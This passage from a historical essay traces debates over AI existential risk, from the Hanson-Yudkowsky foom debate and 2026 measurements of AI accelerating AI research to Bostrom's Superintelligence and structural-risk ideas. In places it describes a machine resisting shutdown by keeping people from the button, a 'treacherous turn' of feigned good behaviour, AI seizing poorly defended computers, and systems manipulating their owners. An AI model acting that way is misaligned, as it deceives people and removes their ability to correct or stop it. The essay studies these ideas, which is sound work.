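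| Whimpers | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses what people value | Competition that erodes core values |

The groups describe outcomes, so one cause can appear in more than one group. A superintelligence with a faulty goal causes a bang if it kills everybody, and a shriek if it keeps a civilisation going but allows it only a tiny part of its potential. A tyrant with perfectly obedient machines can cause the same kind of shriek. Bostrom therefore sometimes placed misspecified goals and societal upheaval in the same group.

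He ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought they were, though only as a starting point for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, behind nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down. In his personal judgement, it would be misguided to put the combined risk of existential disaster from all the dangers on the list below 25%.

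The whimpers differ most from the paperclip scenario because they don't require a programming mistake. Bostrom cited Hanson's argument about a race to colonise space, in which colonists who used some of their resources for art, friendship or comfort would fall behind those who put everything into launching more probes. The fastest would claim most of the available matter, and much of space might eventually contain little except machinery for spreading further. A single world power might be able to stop such a race before it began, but it could also become the repressive regime that Bostrom listed among the shrieks.

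## The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky: one runaway system or a changing economy

Bostrom's paperclip maker could destroy the world only if no rival was able to stop it. In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias whether one machine could get that far ahead of its rivals. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republished the posts with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

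Yudkowsky thought that one project's AI might improve itself until it was more capable than the rest of the world combined. The future would then depend on that machine's goals. Hanson thought progress came from many improvements that people trade, copy and build on. He expected power to stay spread out, so that law, property and competition would matter more than any one machine's values. Earlier writers had often described both kinds of danger together, but Hanson and Yudkowsky treated them as competing forecasts.

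Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about how fast growth could become than about how widely it would spread. Hanson thought the whole economy might one day double in weeks or months, but he doubted that a single project would grow that fast while everyone else stood still.

### UberTool and the computer mouse

Hanson began by asking readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists considering a plan from a firm called UberTool. The firm has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. It plans to keep its main improvements to itself and use each generation of tools to build the next. It expects its costs to eventually fall so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. By his count, no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed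 the growth rate of the world economy.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. Six years later his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped the team much. Most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

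Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Engelbart's tools helped people work together, but the people designing the next version had the same brains as before, whereas an AI that redesigns itself also improves the designer. Yudkowsky used the word "recursivity" for the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson did not see why AIs would build on their past successes any better than teams of people with tools. Engelbart's failure is good evidence that a brilliant head start can come to little, but it is weaker evidence about a loop that also improves the designer.

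### Brains, economies and a nuclear pile

Yudkowsky drew much of his evidence from evolution. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has the same general plan. Natural selection took a few million years to produce this difference, which let humans build cities and spacecraft. Yudkowsky concluded that fairly modest changes to a mind can greatly increase what it can do. He also counted the origin of life as an earlier "world takeover", and Hanson agreed that our form of life seems to have eliminated all trace of any other.

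The human case supports Hanson too. No single person took over the world, and someone who grew up alone on an island would not reach the moon. Much of people's power comes from language, which lets them build on one another's discoveries. This process resembles Hanson's economy more than a mind improving itself in isolation. But people shared almost none of this knowledge with chimpanzees, and AIs might likewise trade improvements among themselves and leave humans behind.

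Hanson preferred to reason from past economic growth. By his estimates, humanity's economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Another jump of similar size would shorten the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Farmers displaced hunters and industry displaced farming, but no single farm or factory took over the world. Hanson attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily than it had when life began, partly because people increasingly shared standards. Two jumps are little evidence for a pattern, though. Yudkowsky also objected that human brains had stayed roughly the same throughout, whereas a self-improving AI would change.

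His other comparison was with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each split causes 0.9994 further splits on average, the reaction shrinks to about a four-hundredth of its original size after 10,000 rounds. At 1.0006, roughly the figure for Fermi's reactor, it grows about 400-fold. AI research might cross a similar threshold after a change that looked just as small. But the comparison gives no reason to think such a threshold is near, and Fermi could calculate his threshold in advance, which nobody can do for AI.

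### The growth equation

A short equation makes the disagreement about self-improvement more precise:

dI/dt = cI^k

Here *I* is the system's ability and dI/dt is the speed at which it improves. The number *c* covers everything else that affects the speed, such as hardware and human researchers. The exponent *k* measures the feedback. When ability rises by 1%, the speed of improvement rises by about *k*%. In the table, every system starts with an ability of 1 and an improvement rate of 10% a year.

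| *k* | First doubling | Second doubling | Growth to 1,000 times the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 612 years |
| 0.9 | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 100 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 69 years |
| 1.1 | 6.7 years | 6.2 years | 50 years |
| 1.5 | 5.9 years | 4.1 years | 19 years |

If *k* is below 1, the system keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. If *k* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If *k* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and ability becomes infinite after 20 years if *k* is 1.5 or 100 years if it is 1.1. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

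Yudkowsky thought self-improvement would probably either peter out or run away, because steady growth would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns. He was right that exponential growth needs a precise value of *k*, but slower growth can still bring great change. With *k* at 0.9, ability grows a thousandfold in a century without running away.

The equation doesn't give the value of *k*, and early measurements may not help much. An observer would have to tell a first doubling of 7.2 years from one of 6.7 to know whether *k* was 0.9 or 1.1. Intelligence also has no natural unit. If a system gains the same number of points every year, its growth is linear on that scale but exponential on one that doubles with each point.

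*k* also need not stay the same. In 1998, Hanson objected to Vinge that people make the easiest improvements first, which implies that *k* falls over time. It can also fall when AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose that training a model has two steps, each needing 50 units of computing. If AI cuts the computing needed for one step by a factor of 100, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. Further improvements to that step will save almost nothing.

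### From fast growth to one winner

Knowing *k* would not be enough to tell whether one project would win, because *I* could stand for the ability of a single machine or of the whole economy. Suppose two projects follow the equation separately and one starts with a 10% lead. After 19 years, the lead has shrunk to 5% if *k* is 0.5 and is still 10% if *k* is 1. If *k* is 1.5, the leader is about 200 times as capable as its rival. But if each project can immediately copy the other's discoveries, neither gets far ahead, however fast they both grow.

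Hanson listed factors that widen or narrow the gap between competitors. The gap widens if past success helps a firm to win again, or if a product depends on a few crucial design choices. Leaks, common standards and dependence on one another's products narrow it. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added several more. For example, very different AIs might be unable to use one another's improvements, and an AI that seized poorly defended computers across the internet could keep other AIs from using them.

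Hanson advised people who feared a single winner to strengthen whatever spreads success more widely. In another post, *Total Tech Wars*, he worried that people who expect the winner to take everything have a reason to start a fight. Yudkowsky did not think a single winner was bad in itself. A mind more powerful than any other could still be Friendly if its goals gave it no reason to hurt people or order them about. But if its goals were bad, nobody could correct it. Rivals would then offer some protection but would not guarantee a good outcome, as Hanson's own scenario of an economy of copied minds had shown.

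### Who has led since 2023

Progress in AI has so far remained competitive. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported that no model had led for as long since. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times after February 2024, and half the leading models held it for about seven weeks or less.

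Stanford HAI (2026) found that four American companies were close together in March 2026 on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. Anthropic was first with 1,503 points and OpenAI fourth with 1,481. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53% of the time, a much smaller lead than the one imagined for the hypothetical company UberTool in the 2008 debate.

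The competition is limited to a few places, however. By Epoch AI's measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The importance of this gap depends on the pace of progress. A project seven months ahead is 1.5 times as capable as its rival if ability doubles every year, but 128 times as capable if it doubles every month. If progress sped up, a seven-month lead that seems harmless now could become decisive.

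These figures support Hanson's view, since competitors have repeatedly caught up. But they cannot refute Yudkowsky's forecast, which was about what would happen once AI did most of the work of improving itself.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure the feedback. They asked when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing. They added two effects: past discoveries may make new ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which can help find still better algorithms. As with *k*, the total must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating.

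They calculated that this would happen if each extra point on Epoch's index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers had reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points on the index over the previous year or so, which works out at about 9% a point. At 15% a point, the engineers would have needed to become about nine times as productive. The economists therefore concluded that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

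The calculation is rough. The economists thought the engineers' estimate was very likely too high, and they had almost no direct evidence on how a more capable model affects research. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by Anthropic's own published measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. It did none of the work fully autonomously. The share of work is also a poor guide to speed, because research would go only about 35% faster if Claude finished its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before.

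For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. It estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, though human researchers were still in control.

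Employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them 12 times as productive. This exceeds the ninefold gain required in the economists' calculation, but the internal model is probably more capable than the one the economists considered. If it scored five points higher, the required gain would rise to almost nineteenfold. Researchers also need computers for their experiments, so making engineers 12 times as fast does not speed up research by the same factor.

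The acceleration might also depend on running many more copies of the models. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing devoted to coding by its own models grew 100-fold in six months. A share cannot keep growing at that rate, so although METR's findings are strong evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, they do not show that the process could sustain itself with fixed resources. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

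Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so METR could not publish it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This secrecy matters to the 2008 debate because Hanson expected leaks to keep competitors close together. If companies can keep their best methods secret and use their best models themselves before releasing them, a public index may understate the leader's advantage.

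Anthropic was thus doing part of what UberTool planned. But UberTool intended to stay closed until it could take over the world, whereas Anthropic sold its models and was preparing to offer shares to the public, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders have some power over a company that still needs customers, investors and chip makers.

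### What the two men said later

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in 2011, and neither persuaded the other. A reviewer in Econlib agreed with Hanson that a superintelligence, if one came, would arrive gradually and in many places. He added that observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination, much as More had argued in 1998. In a 2013 technical report, Yudkowsky framed the question in terms of returns, asking how much more ability a mind gains by using its ability to improve itself.

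In 2017 Yudkowsky thought he had new evidence for his side. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero had learned the board game Go in days by playing against itself, and it beat earlier versions that had studied human games. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, which the Alignment Forum lists among the sequels to the 2008 exchange, he argued that centuries of accumulated human knowledge had turned out to be unnecessary. But unlike most economic tasks, Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise without waiting for results from the real world.

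Language models fit neither man's expectations well. In 2008 Hanson had praised Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand, because he thought AIs mainly lacked knowledge. Language models did need enormous amounts of human knowledge, but they learned it from text by a general method. Yudkowsky later admitted that deep learning, the method behind them, had advanced faster and earlier than his position in the debate had implied. He still expected a runaway once machines were well beyond the most brilliant people, but was less sure how far below that level it might begin.

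The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a broader criticism in *3rd discussion*, draft notes from a later conversation with Yudkowsky. He thought Yudkowsky had relied on one powerful abstraction, self-improvement, without allowing for how messy it becomes in the real world, and so had predicted a dramatic jump with little time for people to learn and prepare. Since GPT-4, people have had some of that time. Models have become useful in AI research while still needing supervision, and outsiders have been able to study the change as it happens.

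Hanson has kept to his position. In 2014 he objected that intelligence is an average over many skills, and that few innovations improve all of them. In 2023 he still thought it unlikely that one system would find improvements far greater than anyone else's before its owners noticed. He can point to nearly two decades in which no project has pulled far ahead of its competitors. Yudkowsky can reply that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that the leading companies have started to hide how it does so.

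## How misspecified goals became the leading picture, 2000 to 2015

Hanson and Yudkowsky never settled whether one machine's goals or the whole economy would matter more, but over the next few years Yudkowsky's concern with the machine's goals came to dominate the study of AI as an existential risk. By 2015 the most detailed arguments were about misspecified goals, while war, unemployment and a gradual loss of control received much less attention.

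### From building AI to making it safe

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000, when Yudkowsky still wanted superintelligence to arrive as soon as possible. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, the Institute gave its main purpose on its tax forms for 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It already aimed for safety, which it planned to achieve by building the AI itself.

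This plan became less attractive once Yudkowsky decided he did not know how to make such a machine safe. The Institute changed the wording on its tax forms in 2007, and over time its aim shifted to reducing the danger from AI built by anyone. Burden finds it unclear exactly when this shift happened. It was probably gradual, since Yudkowsky and a few colleagues were still working between 2005 and 2007 on the mathematics that a Friendly AI would need.

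The Institute also became better at reaching people outside the mailing lists. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits Tyler Emerson, the Institute's director from 2004 to 2009, with moving it to the San Francisco Bay Area, starting an annual conference called the Singularity Summit, and gaining the support of Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. Thiel gave 100,000 dollars in February 2006. After the 2012 conference, the Institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a training company that Kurzweil had co-founded, and took its present name, MIRI. The new name dropped "Singularity", the word that linked the Institute to Kurzweil's optimistic forecasts, but the Institute continued to work on the problem of a machine's goals.

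### A tie in 2008

In July 2008, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford held a conference on global catastrophic risks. Participants filled in an informal survey about the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported these median answers, among others:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
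|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| The worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| The worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Participants' median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause was 19%. They rated nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI as equally likely to cause it, with war one percentage point lower. For disasters that would leave survivors, they thought nanotechnology weapons were a greater danger than AI.

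Unusually, the median for AI was 5% both for a billion deaths and for extinction, which suggests that participants expected an AI disaster on that scale to kill everyone. For war, the median fell from 30% to 4%. Different people may have answered each question, so the medians don't show how any one participant reasoned. But they suggest why people who cared most about extinction might later focus on AI, even if they thought other disasters were more likely to kill millions.

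The survey is weak evidence about the risks themselves. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that it should be read "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and did not state how many people took part. The participants had also chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe. Still, the survey shows that misspecified goals were not yet the leading picture even in this group. Some participants recommended that governments give no funding to technologies such as AI and nanotechnology, while others recommended crash programmes to put them in the right hands. Joy and Yudkowsky had disagreed in much the same way in 2000.

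Bostrom was not concerned only with AI either. Speaking to EarthSky about the conference, he ranked nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, despotism and economic collapse high among near-future dangers. Bostrom (2009) listed engineered viruses, nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent machines among the century's most severe existential risks.

### The sceptical panel

Many AI researchers did not accept that such a problem existed. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. AAAI asked the panel to address "the myths and potential realities" of public anxiety about AI. The members held discussions for several months and met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009.

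*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a coming Singularity and a large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these ideas wanted researchers to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely and to direct attention to nearer-term problems.

Two other groups worked on those problems. One considered how criminals and hostile governments might use AI, for example in malicious software that learns about its victims over a long period and then acts in secret. The other discussed who should pay when an autonomous machine makes a costly mistake, and what happens when machines advise on medical treatment or weapons targeting. These concerns are closer to societal upheaval than to misspecified goals, but Horvitz and Selman did not present them as threats to human survival.

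The panel had a reason to feel comfortable, since Horvitz and Selman noted that AI scientists openly called the field's progress disappointing. Slow progress made an early intelligence explosion less likely, but it gave no reason to think a superintelligence would be safe if someone eventually built one. Progress also sped up soon afterwards. Burden dates the deep learning revolution to 2012, when better hardware let researchers train much larger neural networks.

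Despite its scepticism, the panel supported research into verifying what complex systems might do. Some members also wanted to define "intelligence explosion" better and to treat its possible forms separately.

### Chalmers, Bostrom and the open letter

Not all academics who wrote about dangerous AI focused on misspecified goals. The American legal scholar Richard Posner discussed dangerous AI at length in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, apparently without drawing on Bostrom or Yudkowsky. According to Timelines Wiki, he feared that machines would become self-aware, reconsider their goals and refuse to take orders from a less intelligent species. The Singularity Institute had dismissed this robot rebellion scenario as science fiction.

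The philosopher David Chalmers brought the Institute's concerns to a wider academic audience. He spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2009 and published *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* the next year. He divided Good's argument into three steps: human-level AI, then machines more intelligent than any person, then machines as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. Something such as a disaster or a decision not to build the machines could prevent any of these steps. He thought the first step might take centuries, so a reader could accept the argument without accepting Vinge's dates.

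Chalmers then considered two ways to make such machines safe: giving them good values, or keeping them in a simulated world from which nothing could escape. Vinge's objection to confinement applied to the second method, since a simulated world is useful to people only if information leaves it. This made the choice of values more important. Chalmers also mentioned the danger of an arms race of warring machines, but did not analyse it in similar detail. The journal published two issues of replies in 2012.

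Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought together the arguments about misspecified goals. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, identifies three main features of its case: Bostrom focused on the difficulty of giving a machine the right goals, assumed that AI would probably make a sudden jump in ability, and concluded that an existential catastrophe was likely.

The book's argument depends heavily on the jump, and Hanson had disputed much the same assumption in 2008. Like any hard takeoff, the jump could leave the first machine without rivals and give its makers no second chance. It also supports the idea of a "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it can win. If ability grew gradually, less capable machines would probably try to deceive people earlier and get caught.

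Bostrom still discussed societal upheaval, mainly in a chapter on "multipolar" outcomes, in which many powers share the world after machines surpass people. He compared workers to American horses, whose number fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. Unlike horses, people can own capital. If machines did all the work, capital's share of income would rise from the usual 30% or so to nearly 100%.

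The rest of the chapter develops Hanson's economy of copied minds and adds a fear, which Scott Alexander later shared, of an economy with nobody left to enjoy it. Bostrom thought that minds without pleasure or even consciousness might work more cheaply, and called the result "a Disneyland without children". He also thought that many competing powers might eventually merge into a singleton, perhaps by treaty. But most of the book concerns a single superintelligence and how to control it, so a reader could easily conclude that competition among many powers was a secondary problem.

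The book reached far beyond the community that had produced its arguments. Burden notes that Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* quotes The Economist's reviewer, who concluded that the arrival of a second intelligent species would "deserve hard thinking". The same article criticizes well-known AI researchers for responding with denial instead, and says that some of their arguments hardly merited an answer.

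In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation concerned with existential risk, brought AI researchers and people worried about superintelligence together in Puerto Rico. It then published an open letter on research priorities, which said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Horvitz and Selman signed it, along with Musk, Stephen Hawking and the founders of DeepMind.

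The sceptics could sign the letter without changing their minds. It called for research, as the 2009 panel had done, and the accompanying research agenda covered unemployment, legal liability and autonomous weapons as well as the control of very capable machines. The agenda compared this research to house insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely. The letter therefore shows that work on controlling AI had become respectable, but not that the signatories thought a misspecified goal was the most likely route to disaster.

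### A precise argument and a problem to solve

This picture may have succeeded because its argument was unusually precise. According to Burden, the debate shifted in the 2000s from speculation about the future to reasoning based on decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice. Much of AI research was also moving towards modelling programs as agents that maximise expected value, so a researcher could recognise the paperclip maker as an extreme version of a familiar design.

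The shift toward misspecified goals is well documented, but precision alone can't explain it. Gubrud had calculated how quickly a delay would leave a country outnumbered in a nanotechnology war, and Hanson had built a growth model of machines replacing workers. Both were at least as exact as the paperclip story. The paperclip argument also gained its precision by assuming a mind with one top goal, which people may not have.

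Another advantage of the argument about goals was that it gave AI researchers a problem they could work on themselves. Burden describes a study by Soares and colleagues at MIRI of a machine with a shutdown button. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the machine expects to earn 10 points by continuing its task. If a shutdown earns it only 3 points, it has a reason to keep people away from the button, but if a shutdown earns it 20, it has a reason to frighten them into pressing it.

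Making a shutdown worth exactly 10 points encourages gambling, even though it seems to remove both incentives. A plan with equal chances of earning 20 points and nothing would ordinarily be worth 10 on average. If the machine can force a shutdown whenever the plan goes badly, it gets 20 points half the time and 10 the other half, so the plan is worth 15. The machine would then prefer the gamble to a safe plan worth 12.

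A student can work on this puzzle with pencil and paper, whereas Gubrud's proposal needed inspectors in every country. Technical problems therefore plausibly attracted recruits whom a call for arms control would not have reached. The open letter fits this explanation because it called for more research without calling for anyone to stop. But this evidence does not show how many people chose the subject for that reason.

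### The absence of nanotechnology

Another explanation is that the rival danger, the self-copying assemblers Yudkowsky had expected by about 2010, never appeared, while neural networks began to improve rapidly in 2012. Burden writes that the attention to *Superintelligence* and the success of deep learning together drew people and money into AI safety. Someone comparing the two technologies in 2014 had good reason to find AI more urgent than the participants in the 2008 survey had found it.

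Nanotechnology's failure to arrive may explain why concern about a machine's goals spread after 2008, but not where that concern came from. Yudkowsky had made those goals his main concern by about 2003, when he and Bostrom still took nanotechnology very seriously. Some kinds of societal upheaval also didn't depend on nanotechnology. Machines could still replace workers, and governments could still fight over AI. Better AI should have made those dangers seem more urgent too.

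### Funders and forums

The people worried about misspecified goals also had better institutions. Hanson started Overcoming Bias in 2006, and Yudkowsky's posts there became the starting material for LessWrong, a community site that opened in 2009 and drew many readers into discussions of AI safety. Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog, and his side of the 2008 debate depended mainly on him even as the community around LessWrong grew.

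Funding followed a similar pattern. Timelines Wiki lists Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, as key early funders. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute 10 million dollars for research in January 2015, and the foundation Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority the following year. These larger sums came after Bostrom's book, so they could not have produced its arguments, but they may have helped those arguments remain the leading ones by paying researchers to develop them.

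*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) gives the fullest account of how the AI safety community sustains itself. It describes an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Members recruit and advise one another through online forums and career programmes, forecast AI progress, publish safety research and run prize competitions. Each activity supports the others. For example, a student may discover the subject on a forum, take a job at a technology company and then read safety papers that colleagues have posted on the same forum.

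Ahmed and colleagues document these practices well, but some of their most important examples come from after 2015. The FTX Future Fund, for example, which spent a cryptocurrency fortune on such causes, began making grants in 2022. Their account therefore explains how the community spread its ideas better than it explains why the community first adopted them. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers who built their own intellectual world outside the universities escaped some of academia's bad habits but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

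A reader commenting on Adamczewski's essay suggested that surely some people in 2010 thought the main danger from AI was its use by bad people, but the community did not yet include them. Specialists in arms control or employment might also have worried about machines without joining a forum on existential risk. If so, misspecified goals became the leading picture partly because of who took part in the discussion. Nobody has counted the people outside it, so this remains a conjecture.

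### From Carrico to Gebru and Torres

Some critics gave the harsher explanation that the community resembled a religion. *The Superlative Summary* (2007), a blog post by the rhetoric scholar Dale Carrico, attracted a long discussion of this charge. A reader using the name Utilitarian summarised Carrico's views in ten points and answered them. As Utilitarian understood him, Carrico thought that believers in the Singularity were cultists awaiting superhuman beings, that transhumanists took too little notice of mainstream scepticism, and that enthusiasts for nanotechnology neglected its politics.

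Utilitarian accepted much of the second and third points but rejected the first, arguing that critics could find religious motives in environmentalism or socialism too and would still have to examine the arguments. Another commenter, jimf, replied that a truly impartial examination could not happen inside the movement because of its "cultism". Utilitarian answered that Kurzweil, Bostrom, Moravec and Yudkowsky criticised one another and that the movement had no single guru, though some of them had uncritical fans. The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky a year later supports this answer. But the two agreed on much that outsiders doubted, so their disagreements could not replace outside criticism.

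Utilitarian also thought that the Singularity Institute would have a substantial chance of success only if it attracted much of the world's best talent, perhaps through a major effort by Thiel or others like him. The commenter jimf suspected that the really clever people had better things to do. Some such people had signed the open letter by 2015, which weakens the charge that only believers could take the subject seriously, although the claims they endorsed were much weaker than Yudkowsky's.

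The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a broader accusation in a 2024 paper. They used the acronym TESCREAL for a group of beliefs that begins with transhumanism and includes Extropianism, effective altruism and longtermism, and they traced these beliefs to eugenics. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page about the paper from Gebru's research institute, presents the beliefs as a main motive for attempts to build artificial general intelligence. Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that Gebru and Torres wanted developers to build systems with a well-defined purpose instead of artificial general intelligence.

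In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argued that these ideologies are a central reason why companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind pursue general AI. In Torres's account, some believers began to fear general AI only as people came closer to building it. But Yudkowsky became frightened in the early 2000s, when nobody was close to building it, and Wiener and Good had described the danger around 1960.

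The evidence for the influence on companies is better. Shane Legg argued with Yudkowsky about safety in 2008 and co-founded DeepMind two years later, with Thiel as an early investor. Musk praised *Superintelligence* in 2014 and helped found OpenAI in 2015. The ideas clearly reached the founders, but the founders might have done the same without them, since general AI also promised profit, scientific fame and military power.

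Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label explains anything, given how loosely the beliefs it groups together are connected. It can't explain why misspecified goals, rather than societal upheaval, became the leading picture of AI catastrophe. Gebru and Torres could apply it equally to Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who had all taken part in the Extropians list but expected different futures. Tracing their ideas back to eugenics would not show which of them was right, either.

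The critics are more convincing about what the leading picture left out. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* argues that Wiener's 1960 warning presents existential danger as inherent in machines, separate from how people use them. Hibbard had tried to keep attention on the owners by asking who would choose a superintelligence's values. Solving the shutdown button problem would not answer his question, because the owner could still decide never to press the button.

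## How societal catastrophe returned to the debate after 2018

After 2018, several researchers asked how the world could still go wrong if each AI system served its owner well enough. They described how competition and dependence could lead to catastrophe without one dominant machine. Most of these ideas have precursors in the early debate, only some of which the later writers cite.

### Railways, brakes and structural risk

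By 2019, people working on AI policy usually divided AI's dangers into misuse, in which someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division leaves out "structural" risk, which comes from the situation people are in.

Their example was the railways before the First World War. Because timetables interlocked, governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. According to one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis among mostly defensive governments into a general war. The railways worked as intended, though historians still dispute how much they contributed to the war.

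One test of whether a risk is structural is whether it would decrease if a single person behaved differently. Stopping a terrorist prevents that terrorist's attack, but if a risk is structural, anyone else in the same position would probably do much the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what triggered the slide.

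AI could make escalation more likely. If it helped a country track an enemy's missiles and submarines, the enemy would be under pressure to escalate first, even if it wanted only to defend itself. Gubrud had made a similar argument in 1997 about tiny sensors in the oceans.

Competition can also make AI itself more dangerous. An Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018 had detected the victim early enough to brake. But engineers had turned off the emergency brake, fearing that an oversensitive system would look bad beside their competitors' cars. Vinge had predicted in 1993 that people would drop safety rules that reduced a machine's performance.

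Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention neither Gubrud nor Vinge. They reasoned from political science and did not claim that structural risks would end humanity. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that the category can overlap with accidents and misuse. The Uber crash was both an accident and a result of competition. The idea is more useful for finding remedies than for classifying disasters. A safety rule binding every company might have saved the victim of the crash, though better vision software would not have.

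### Getting what people can measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) brought a similar concern into the discussion of existential risk. Christiano doubted that catastrophe would come from a single malicious system surprising its makers, at least without a fast takeoff. He described two other ways catastrophe could happen, one slow and one sudden.

The slow version begins with machine learning's reliance on trial and error, which requires a result that someone can measure soon. A system can try many messages and learn which ones persuade Bob to vote for Alice. It can't learn in the same way to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the society he wants, because no quick measurement would show whether it had succeeded. As AI improves, society therefore gets much better at persuading people and raising profits than at finding the truth or living well.

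Suppose that preventing a crime costs 5,000 dollars and discouraging a victim from reporting one costs 500. With a million dollars, a police force can prevent 200 crimes or suppress 2,000 reports. An AI system that its owners judge by reported crime will suppress reports. If the police survey victims instead, the system may learn to influence the victims' answers.

Christiano expected such repairs to work for a while. Eventually repairing the measures would become too complex for people and would itself need trial and error. Investors would own ever more profitable companies, but their advisers would manipulate them into believing they had some effect on the world. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

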